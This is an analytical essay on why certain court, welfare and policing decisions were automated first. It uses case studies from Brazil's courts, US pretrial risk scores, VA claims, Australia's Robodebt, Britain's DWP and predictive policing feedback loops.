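Brazil is the clearest example of a country that digitized its courts first and then produced many AI tools. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) traces the process to a 2006 law that authorized electronic court records. By 2021, 97.2% of new cases arrived electronically. Courts had developed their own case systems, and many of these could not exchange data, so the National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, built a central repository called CODEX. It combines structured fields with the full text of documents from about 337 million proceedings, and developers can use it to train models. Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil who helped draft the council's rules on generative AI. Ferrari and colleagues say the electronic files laid the foundation for AI in the courts.

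A 2019 handbook documented 14 early initiatives, and Belli, Nunes and colleagues (2026) report in *Courting AI* that the courts have since announced more than 100.

The best-known system is Victor, which the Supreme Court began using in 2018. The court may refuse an appeal unless it raises a constitutional question of general importance, which the court calls a theme. Once the court has ruled on a theme, lower courts apply the ruling to all similar cases. Clerks used to match each incoming appeal to a theme by hand. Victor suggests a match or reports that it is uncertain, and a civil servant makes the decision. Ferrari and colleagues explain that the developers trained Victor on 28 themes for which there were enough past decisions, so the supply of labelled cases determined which themes it could recognize. Belli and colleagues count 27 themes and describe them as the most common, so the effect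 of labelled data again can't be separated from the effect of case volume.

Many documents were stored as images, so part of Victor converts them into clean text that a program can read. As with the medical files at the US Social Security Administration, developers did some of the digitizing in order to automate. They did this because of the court's workload. The types of case that Victor handles made up about 79% of the more than 700,000 lawsuits that reached the court between 2014 and 2025. In 2024 the court issued 115,563 opinions, while the US Supreme Court issued 60. The Brazilian court reported 95% accuracy and a saving of about 22,000 working hours every six months, but it published those figures when it announced the system, so the saving was probably an estimate.

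Later tools took on tasks closer to the judges' own work. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, uses a program called Athos to group appeals that raise similar questions. Since late 2024 the Supreme Court has had MARIA, which drafts summaries of justices' votes and of the facts in appeals. The order of these tools, from classifying to grouping to drafting, matches advances in AI models at least as closely as advances in the digitization of court files.

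Many projects did not last. *Transforming Justice* (Suriani and Pacheco, 2025) used the National Council of Justice's project data to study the years 2021 to 2023. The number of projects rose by 238%, yet by 2023 the courts had retired or stopped developing more than 65% of them. Prior digitization can explain this pattern. If the data already exist, a judge with a programmer can start a project cheaply, and the court loses little by dropping it. A court that had spent millions on digitizing files for one purpose would probably have chosen more carefully and given up less easily. But courts also retire tools when better ones appear. Ferrari and colleagues note that courts have abandoned older programs for drafting decisions as generative AI has improved, although this can explain only part of the losses up to 2023, when generative tools were new. High turnover is also a reason to be sceptical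 of lists of projects, since a count of announcements includes many tools that nobody uses.

The United States has more scattered courts than Brazil and fewer tools built for them. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this to decentralized governance, concern for due process and judges' autonomy, and bad early experiences with risk scores. American courts have run local pilots without a national plan. The contrast with Brazil fits the records explanation, but Brazil also had a council that could coordinate court policy nationally, and about 83.8 million cases were pending across its 91 courts in 2023. Each judge there closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of digital files. Within Brazil, 12 years passed between the 2006 law and Victor, so electronic files were not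 sufficient. Good records also didn't lead to automation everywhere, since the council's 2020 rules kept AI out of criminal sentencing and risk assessment.

### Risk scores before trial in the United States

American courts adopted algorithms on a large scale to score the risk of releasing defendants before trial. After an arrest, a judge must quickly decide whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. The judge is supposed to consider whether the person will return to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime.

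Attempts to standardize this decision are older than digital criminal records. In the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s, staff interviewed defendants about their jobs, homes and families and recommended release for those with strong ties to the community. An interview takes staff time, someone has to check the answers, and the defendant may refuse to talk. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private funder now called Arnold Ventures, introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013 as a tool that needs no interview. Court staff can fill it in from nine items that are already in court and criminal records:

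- the person's age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier violent convictions
- missed court hearings in the past two years
- missed court hearings before that
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

The PSA converts these items into points and adds them up. For the risk of missing court, a pending charge, an earlier conviction and a missed hearing more than two years ago each count one point. A single missed hearing in the past two years counts two points, or four if there were several. Someone with a pending charge, an old conviction and one hearing missed last year has four points, which the published table converts to a score of 4 out of 6. A second score estimates the risk of a new arrest, and a flag marks a raised risk of a new violent arrest. Many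 places add a chart, called a decision-making framework, that turns the scores and the charge into a recommendation.

Here existing records affected which facts the score could use more than which decision the courts automated. Bail was already a target for standard scales when staff had to collect the information in person. Moving to recorded items made a score cheap enough to produce for every arrest, but it removed the facts that only an interview supplies. The file shows that a person missed a hearing but not that they were in hospital that day, much as the Dutch police register could show an earlier speeding offence but not the reason for it. Apart from cost, another argument for leaving out the interview is that questions about jobs and housing penalize poor defendants. The foundation maintained that recorded items predicted just as well without them.

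Pretrial release falls somewhere in the middle on suitability for automation. A court can check whether a released defendant came back, though not what a detained defendant would have done. Nobody can check in this way whether a sentence for rape was right. The law gives no if/then rule for pretrial release. Someone wrongly detained can lose a job or a home before any conviction, and defendants have a right to a hearing.

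Places had been using the PSA for several years before anyone published a randomized test of it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and co-authors, reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which the researchers believed was the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. At the first hearing there, the judge mainly chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a written promise to return. The judge can also order monitoring, drug testing or staying away from a particular person. The researchers had the scores calculated for every case but gave them to the judge, along with the recommendation, only in randomly chosen cases.

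The published analysis covers 1,891 cases. The judge's choice between cash and signature matched the recommendation about 76% of the time in the 948 cases where the judge saw the scores, and about 70% of the time in the 943 where the judge did not. So the PSA moved some decisions towards its recommendations, but *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* found little overall effect on how often the judge imposed cash bail or on how defendants behaved afterwards. There were hints that the scores led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the PSA rated as risky.

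A later analysis by members of the same team, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), tested whether the decisions became more accurate. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, or released on signature someone who would have done neither. They compared the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. No court had let the PSA decide alone, so they estimated its accuracy from the randomized cases. Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them less accurate, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who did not need it.

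The trial took place in one county with few judges, so it can't rule out larger effects elsewhere. The effect may have been small because a judge at a first hearing can usually see the defendant's criminal history anyway. The score summarizes nine items from that history, whereas interview answers might have told the judge something new.

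## Which welfare decisions were automated first, and why those?

Some welfare agencies let software make decisions, whereas courts use it to prepare decisions that a person then makes. This is partly because most benefits follow if/then rules, so a computer can work out the payment once the agency knows the facts. Getting the facts is harder, such as what caused a veteran's death, how much a claimant earned in a given fortnight, or whether the claimant lives with a partner. An agency may hold some of these in its own database and have to ask another body for others, and some are not recorded anywhere.

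### Death benefits for veterans' survivors in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans whose deaths the law links to military service. A survivor can qualify if the veteran had a 100% rating for a service-related disability at death, or if a service-related condition caused the death. VA already has the ratings on file because it assigns them itself, in steps of 10 from 0 to 100%, but it has to read a death certificate to learn the cause of death.

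VA automated grants based on the rating in 2014 and began automating decisions about the cause of death in November 2019. VA officials gave these dates in their reply to *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The inspectors' own account starts in May 2020, when, according to VA staff, the department began phasing in the system.

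The availability of digital records would explain this order, but so would the kind of judgment each decision requires. Comparing a stored rating with 100 takes no medical judgment, while linking a death to military service often does. The law also made the 2014 grants easier, since VA can pay those survivors without waiting for a formal claim.

For claims that depend on the cause of death, the software scans documents such as the application and death certificate, extracts data from them, and applies rules that benefits staff wrote and programmers coded. If the claim meets every rule, the system writes the decision, authorizes the payment, and produces the letter without anyone having to look at the case. Otherwise, VA staff handle the claim in the traditional way.

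The software can therefore grant a claim but never refuse one. The Social Security Administration had a similar rule when it let examiners grant, but not deny, quick disability claims without a medical expert. Restricting the software this way limits the harm from its errors, because only a person can wrongly refuse a claim, the worst mistake for a grieving family. The software can still pay someone who does not qualify, or pay too little.

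VA OIG estimated that the system granted about 8,100 claims between September 2023 and August 2024, and examined 160 of them. The evidence supported most of the grants. Nine of the 160 led to wrong payments, or about 420 cases (5%) when weighted to represent all the decisions. Because nine cases are few, the inspectors reported a cautious minimum of 2% of grants and at least $2.7 million in wrong payments, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The errors included granting benefits for a condition unrelated to military service, not checking that the claimant was eligible, choosing the wrong starting date and leaving out an allowance for a caregiver's help.

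Problems with the explanations were far more common. At least 8,000 decisions or letters did not document the evidence as the law requires. Most decisions listed only the death certificate, even when the software might also have relied on proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. At least 7,000 letters left out the findings in the survivor's favour, which generally bind VA if it looks at the claim again. VA maintained that its automated decisions comply with the law, although in 2025 its staff had agreed with the inspectors about the missing evidence and findings. It promised to improve the letters.

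A flaw in a rule repeats in every case the rule covers. In April 2020 a VA analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate, and the agency closed the report the same month without changing anything. Inspectors found similar errors in 20 decisions from September and October 2025. A single correction to the program could have prevented thousands of such errors, an advantage automation has over retraining staff.

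VA's manual required a long explanation of each decision, and nearly all the automated decisions lacked one. After the inspectors raised this in March 2025, VA dropped the requirement for decisions by staff as well as software. Staff had often written short explanations too, so the software was not the only reason to drop it. The inspectors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but noted that the software cannot identify cases that need a longer one.

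### Blood pressure claims

The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that pays these benefits, opened an office for automation in October 2021. Its first project began that December in Boise, Idaho, with claims from veterans who already had a rating for high blood pressure and wanted a higher one. The agency said it chose this condition because it had "objective evaluation criteria", according to VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). The regulations tie ratings for high blood pressure, unlike those for depression, to a measurement. For example, a diastolic (lower) reading that is predominantly 100 or more earns a 10% rating, and one that is predominantly 110 or more earns 20%.

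The agency's stated reason is therefore suitability, which counts against the strong version of the records claim. In interviews with the inspectors, officials gave a second reason, which was that they expected a coming law on toxic exposure to cover high blood pressure. The agency later denied knowing this, and VA OIG removed the remark from its findings but stood by its account of the interviews. The denial is plausible because the president signed the law eight months after the project began and the law mainly concerned new claims.

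But the project also relied on existing records. VA runs hospitals and clinics, so it had blood pressure readings in its treatment files. Normally one employee gathers the evidence and another, the rater, decides the claim. In the Boise project, a program gathered blood pressure readings and related medicines from VA's treatment records, listed them on a summary sheet, and put the sheet in the veteran's electronic folder. From January 2022 it also used image-to-text software to search documents already in the folder, some of them handwritten. The rater then used the sheet to choose a rating. Each sheet carried a note that it did not cover every source and that the rater still had to check the rest.

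VA OIG examined 60 of the 183 claims that the project completed by September 2022 and found duplicate, wrong or missing evidence on the sheets for 28 of them. One sheet gave a reading dated 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. The program couldn't search some health records, including ones from the Department of Defense and private doctors, because the systems held data in incompatible forms. In the earlier sample 11 of 30 sheets were faulty, compared with 17 of 30 in the later one. The rise could be chance with samples this small, but there was no sign of improvement.

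Even an accurate reading could mislead, because the sheets did not record whether a nurse took it during a routine visit or in an emergency room. The regulation requires the predominant, or usual, pressure, and a person in pain may have an unusually high reading. In another case, the treatment records held three readings from the same day, only one high enough for an increase. The sheet showed two, including the high one. The rater seems to have relied on the sheet and granted an increase that the full record did not support.

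The inspectors judged 16 of the 60 decisions inaccurate and mostly blamed unclear guidance. A manager in the automation office had emailed the Boise staff that one reading could be enough if it agreed with the other evidence, but the agency's manual required three readings at a disability examination. Reviewers later rechecked 35 automated cases that raters had decided on a single reading, and 27 needed correcting. VA's lawyers saw little legal risk in using one reading, but VA's health service advised in a medical opinion that one was not enough. In January 2023 the offices involved agreed to require three readings and to provide an examination for any veteran whose file had fewer.

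The dispute over guidance was also partly about records. If one blood pressure reading is enough, a rater can decide many claims from the file, but if three are necessary, some veterans have to see an examiner first. The email therefore made the existing records look more complete than they were. High blood pressure had looked like an ideal condition to automate because its rating depends on a number, but the rating also depends on how many readings there are and the circumstances in which they were taken. An agency that checks only whether the rule is clear will miss gaps in the records needed to apply it.

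The 27% error rate does not measure how much harm the sheets did, because the inspectors did not measure errors in a matching group of ordinary claims. The agency argued that there was no direct link between the sheets and the accuracy of decisions, and that the inspectors had judged an early prototype. By its own figures, processing took 25.1 days for automated claims and 61.3 days for ordinary ones, but an official acknowledged that staff may have given the automated claims priority. The agency had added 56 more diagnostic codes to the programme by January 2023, before settling these questions.

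### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used records that were complete for tax purposes but didn't show income by fortnight, which the benefit rule required. The scheme recovered supposed overpayments of unemployment and other benefits. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, pays these by the fortnight, and the amount falls as a person's income in that fortnight rises. Claimants reported their earnings to Centrelink each fortnight, but employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office only once a year.

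The tax office therefore had an annual figure for almost every employee in digital form, and a 1990 law already allowed tax and benefit records to be matched by computer. The fortnightly figures were on payslips and in the payroll files of many thousands of employers. When the annual figure was higher than the income people had declared, staff used to pick the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year, and ask the claimant or the employer for details.

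The government tried out a cheaper method in 2015 and moved it online in 2016. The system sent people letters requesting an explanation of the mismatch. If they didn't reply or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, it spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment on the tax record. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her income for the year is A$26,000. If the tax record lists that income as covering the whole year, dividing it by 26 assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation shows A$13,000 of undeclared income.

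A simplified income test with invented figures illustrates the debt this creates. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | In work | On benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due after averaging | none claimed | A$50 |

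Averaging makes it look as if she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so the system bills her A$5,850 when she owes nothing. The method is exact for someone whose pay never changes, but people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year are very unlikely to have such steady pay.

The income test is arithmetic, so it suits a computer well. But Centrelink automated a guess at the missing input, and the guess was wrong for the people the scheme targeted. The agency could have used its legal powers to get payslips from employers, but that would have taken staff time in every case. The annual data cost almost nothing per case, and the people who got the letters bore the losses from errors. In the formula for the gain from automation, D was close to zero and e × L was large but missing from the agency's budget. This strongly supports the claim that available records can pull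 an agency towards a bad project. The records don't explain the timing, though, because the tax data had been available for matching for about 25 years. The government's search for budget savings explains the timing better.

Averaging income was legally flawed because social security law based entitlement on income in particular fortnights. The government could claim a debt only if it had evidence about those fortnights, and an average does not show what someone earned in any one of them. The scheme also left people to disprove debts the government had not proved. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal indicated that the law did not need to change. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped relying on averaging alone. It announced refunds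 in May 2020.

In June 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The commission's 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

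In 2018 the tax office began requiring employers to report wages each time they paid staff, and in December 2020 Centrelink started using those reports to fill in claimants' earnings for them. If the government had waited a few years, it could have checked most earnings using data in the form the rule required.

### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

Britain already had data of that kind. Universal Credit is a monthly benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Employers report wages to the tax authority each payday, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses those reports to adjust employees' benefit every month. DWP still depends on claimants for facts that employers don't report. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, lists the main reasons Universal Credit was overpaid in 2024–25.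 Undeclared earnings, mainly among self-employed people, accounted for £1,621 million, undeclared partners for £1,164 million, and undeclared savings and other assets for £938 million.

To find such cases, DWP set up Targeted Case Review in 2022, in which staff check existing claims one by one. They had reviewed more than a million by March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), and the department aimed to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. But the National Audit Office reported that only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24%. Four out of five reviews therefore took up staff time and troubled claimants without finding an error, so DWP had an obvious reason to want a better way of choosing which claims to review.

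In November 2026 the department was testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Choosing whom to check suits software better than deciding who is entitled, because a wrong choice leads to an unnecessary review but need not stop the benefit. The review is still a burden, and critics raised concerns about bias, transparency and stress on claimants.

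In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and with what results for different groups. DWP replied in *Social Security Benefits* (2026), published by UK Parliament, that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures on referrals or their outcomes. The reply is compatible with the November test, because a model can pick a claim for review and an employee can then refer it to investigators. Someone who read only the reply could easily conclude that AI had no part in the process.

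Some form of automated selection already existed before the new model. A discussion on rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers, titled *'There will always be a human intervention'*, quotes a legal blog's description of a "risk-based system" that assessed every Universal Credit claim older than six months and suggested a sample for review. The discussion also includes a complaint that DWP blacked out much of its own assessment of the process, so outsiders cannot easily compare the old system with the new model.

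The data for such a model come from several places. Claimants apply for Universal Credit online, so their declarations are digital from the start. Employers' wage reports arrive through the tax authority. DWP also has agreements with other public bodies to help check housing, student, mortgage and immigration status, with a credit-reference company to help find undeclared partners, and with banks to help find savings and stays abroad. Past reviews could supply the labels, since each one records whether a claim was correct.

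DWP trained its earlier machine-learning model in much this way. The model dates from 2021–22 and looks for suspicious requests for advances, which are loans to new Universal Credit claimants. It learned from past claimants' data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. According to the Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), the model scores each new claim, DWP pauses payment on those with high scores while a person reviews them, and the result goes back into the model. Staff therefore mostly label claims the model has already flagged, and it learns much less about the rest.

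DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, or at most about £700 for each of the roughly 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. By comparison, undeclared earnings cost £1,621 million in a single year. The department credited wider improvements in its controls with preventing far more fraud in advances.

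DWP had also piloted models for partners, self-employment, savings and housing, which cover the largest losses. Yet in October 2025 the National Audit Office counted only one deployed machine-learning model, with four others in development or testing. The records explanation fits this order well, because an advance leaves a request and sometimes a fraud referral on file, while a self-employed person's cash income may leave no record. DWP may also have started with advances because it pays them quickly, before staff can check much, and because trying a new tool on a small loan is safer than trying it on a family's whole income.

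DWP's 2022 plan against fraud promised powers to improve access to other organizations' data, and the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 now lets it require banks to look for accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings. The government picked the problem and then passed a law to get the records, the reverse of the order the strong version predicts.

The department has also left good records unused. When someone receives two benefits, one often counts as income for the other, and DWP's own files show both. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26, across the benefits it measured that year, because it failed to take income from other benefits into account. DWP classed some of these errors as the claimant's, although it already had the correct figure. The correction is little more than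 a subtraction, so the decision is suitable for automation and has good records, yet the errors continue. Incompatible formats may be part of the reason, since the auditors recommended in 2025 that DWP put its claimant data into a common format.

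## Which policing decisions were automated first, and why those?

Police can't patrol everywhere, so someone has to choose where to send officers, much as the DWP has to choose which claims to review. For much of the 20th century, commanders chose using experience and pins on a map. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) traces software forecasting to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then the Los Angeles police chief, began working with federal officials on predicting crime. The US Justice Department's research arm paid seven agencies to develop models in 2009 and supported trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. Two kinds of tools emerged, one forecasting where crime would happen and the other forecasting who would be involved.

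Patrol was an early target for automation, but fingerprint matching came earlier. From the 1980s, police forces paid to scan paper fingerprint cards so that computers could search them. This counts against the strong version of the claim that existing digital records determine which decisions are automated first, since fingerprint matching suits a computer and forces digitized the cards in order to automate it.

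Deciding where to patrol is moderately suited to automation. No law specifies which street should get a car, so there is no rule to program. A force can easily check whether someone reported a crime in the chosen place, but not whether the patrol prevented one. Sending a car to a quiet street requires no hearing and wastes an hour, although the people officers stop there may feel the effects for longer. Since the records were good too, patrol software as a whole does little to show which explanation is right. Which crimes the software covered is more informative.

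### Burglary and car theft

A report of a burglary or a stolen car has a type, a place and a time. American police were already storing these fields for other reasons. In 1994 Bratton, then running the New York police, introduced CompStat, a system of regular meetings at which commanders answered for the crime counts shown on computer maps. The recorded time of a burglary can be less exact than the place, because a family that comes home on Sunday may know only that it happened after Friday.

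PredPol, a Californian company, sold the best-known software for place-based prediction, which forecasts where crime will happen and leaves out who will commit it. Its founders said it used only the type, place and time of past crimes and nothing about individuals. The program laid a grid over the city, with squares about 150 metres wide, and estimated a crime rate for each square. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the method comes from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely:

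rate today = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.1 burglaries a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. A burglary this morning adds 0.02, which raises the rate to 0.12. After a week, the increase has halved. Each day the program ranks the squares by rate, and the police send officers to the ones at the top. Raising the rate after a crime is reasonable for burglary, because burglars often return to streets where they have succeeded.

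The analogy with earthquakes fails because crime data are collected differently. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an article by Haskins on earthquakes: "you have seismographs everywhere – wherever an earthquake happens, you'll find it". The police learn of a crime only if someone tells them or an officer comes across it. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the most recent US figures on how often the police learn of each type of crime, based on a survey that asks people whether they have been victims and whether the police found out.

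| Crime | Share known to police, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Car theft | 75.0% |
| Robbery | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 69.1% |
| Domestic violence | 64.5% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 40.7% |
| Simple assault | 40.4% |
| Other theft | 25.4% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 23.6% |

The figures for violent crime are uncertain. The share reported to the police a year earlier was 42.4% for robbery and 46.0% for rape and sexual assault, and victims' habits are unlikely to have changed so much in a year. The 2024 figures come from only half the usual sample, because the other half answered a new questionnaire. The smaller sample is the most likely reason for the jump in reporting of violent crime, according to Jeff Asher's *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*. The wording of the questions also matters. The new questionnaire produced an estimate of 910,530 rapes and sexual assaults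 for 2024, according to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, while the old one produced 560,890. The shares of car thefts and burglaries reported to the police barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

Police forces heard about a larger share of domestic violence than of burglary, even on the lower 2023 figure of 47.7%, yet vendors built their products around burglary and car theft. The table therefore does not support the simplest records explanation, that forces mapped the crimes they heard about most. One likely reason for the vendors' choice is that an officer driving past can deter a burglar but can't see violence inside a home. Fraud has no clear location to map, since the victim may not know about it for months and the offender may be in another country. Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so it gets into the records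 mostly where officers are already looking.

Burglary and car theft came first because their reports had the right fields and because patrols, which forces already had, could plausibly do something about them. The second reason concerns how well these crimes suited automation, rather than prior digitization.

### How patrols change the records

Suppose two districts have equal true crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other, perhaps because they used to patrol the first more. Every day they send their only patrol to the district with the higher count, and the patrol records one crime there. The patrol therefore goes to the first district every day, and after 100 days the counts are 160 and 40, because no officer was in the second district to record its crimes. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, and a commander would probably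 take this as proof that the patrols were going to the right place, even though both districts had the same amount of crime.

The error remains even if the police divide their time in proportion to the counts. The first district then gets about 60 of the next 100 days, and the counts become roughly 120 and 80. Its share of the total stays at 60%, so the police never learn that the districts are alike.

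Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in real police data in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime without police data, they combined a synthetic population of Oakland, California, built to match the city's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey that asked people about drug use. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and poor residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the rest of the city.

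Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it flagged. Police following the program would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. In a second run, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the program's forecasts for the targeted squares and for the other squares grew wider than in the first run.

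This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not patrol this way. The Markup (2021), an investigative technology news site, later pointed out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. The drug-use estimates also placed each user's offences at home. HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, defends this in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, saying that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the second result does not depend on the estimates, because finding extra crimes in targeted places would make even representative data unrepresentative. That seems right, though the 20% was an assumption. Drug crime is also the worst case for this kind of software, because so much of it enters the records through police activity.

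Ensign and colleagues worked out the general mathematics a year later using an urn model, in which a jar holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, go to that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting balls. With 60 red and 40 black at the start, it nearly always ends up between 50% and 70%. The result is worse if the rates differ. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, then in the model B eventually gets all the patrols. The two colours grow like savings accounts with slightly different interest rates, so the faster one ends up with nearly all the money.

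This drift can take a very long time. Starting from equal counts, B's count would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B drew 90% of the patrols, so the example shows the direction of the drift but is no guide to its speed. A program that forgets old crimes drifts faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated forgetting by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, using Oakland's counts and estimated drug use. Within 1,000 simulated days, the police were sending every patrol to the district with the most crime, though its true share of crime would have justified only 56.7% or 61.0% of patrols, depending on the comparison district.

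The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share where patrols are more frequent. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 go to B, and each finds one crime. The police discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine for each district and correctly shows that their crime rates are equal. In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm back to roughly the true rates, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. The police can do this without access to the vendor's code, because they only need to filter the input data.

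But the correction requires a police force to know where its patrols went and which crimes those patrols discovered. When The Markup asked 38 police departments that had used PredPol's software for records of patrols in the predicted squares, only two supplied any, and one of those had two days' worth. The others said they had no such records or that the records were not public. Many departments may never have collected this data.

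### Victims' reports

Much of the data behind burglary and car theft forecasts comes from victims, who call the police whether or not a patrol has been past. This is the usual reply to the feedback argument, and it answers much of it. In the example with two equal districts, suppose victims in each also report five crimes a day. After 100 days the counts are 660 and 540, so the first district's share of recorded crime falls from 60% to 55%. If victims in each report only one crime a day, the counts are 260 and 140, and the share rises to 65%. Patrols still distort the data, by an amount that depends on the share of records they produce.

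Ensign and colleagues' equations give a similar result. When police give reported and discovered crimes equal weight, and victims report at the true rate, the district with the 10% rate gets about 46% of patrols instead of the 48% it should get. If the other district's rate is 20%, the 10% district gets about 27% instead of 33%. The runaway feedback disappears, but a moderate error remains. Ensign and colleagues stress that error more than the improvement, partly because forecasts are most useful to police when districts differ. Their simulation of PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

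These calculations assume that people everywhere report the same share of crimes, which is false. The Markup cites a federal study from 2012 in which black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to call the police than white and richer ones. If two districts have the same number of burglaries, but victims report half of them in one and a quarter in the other, the first will appear to have twice as many. This error comes from residents' habits and need not grow with each patrol. Policing can also discourage people from calling. The Markup describes research in New York that found fewer calls to the city's general helpline in neighbourhoods where the police used more force. If calls to the police fall in the same way, heavy policing would lower the crime count in those neighbourhoods, whereas the loop would raise it.

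So the feedback loop is a strong objection to a map of drug arrests but a weak one to a map of car thefts. Most forecasts fall in between, because police databases mix both kinds of record. Patrols still become more concentrated in simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested several allocation systems on a model of Baltimore. In one example with 40 officers over 300 days, patrols were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods on the last day than on the first.

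### How well the predictions worked

PredPol's main evidence was randomized field trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, in south-east England, which Mohler, Short and colleagues published in 2015. The map squares that the program chose captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those that police analysts chose. In Los Angeles, crime fell by an average of 7.4% where patrols followed the program, while patrols that followed analysts had no significant effect. The trials were stronger evidence than most police technology has, but founders of PredPol and a Los Angeles police officer co-wrote the paper. RAND, which was independent of the vendors, found no statistically significant difference in property crime in Shreveport between districts that used forecasts and those that used ordinary crime maps.

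The two results need not conflict. R Street Institute notes that patrolling known hotspots is supported by some of the strongest evidence in criminology. A forecast helps only if it improves on those patrols, and an experienced analyst with an ordinary map already knows most of the hotspots.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) is the best-known outside check. It examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted square during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100, or less than 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary, the crime that should have suited the method best.

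The Markup left out squares that officers had visited, because a patrol might have deterred the predicted crime and made a good prediction look bad. Officers had visited only 129 squares, and including them made no significant difference to the results. Plainfield officials said those visits were coincidental and that they never used the program to direct patrols.

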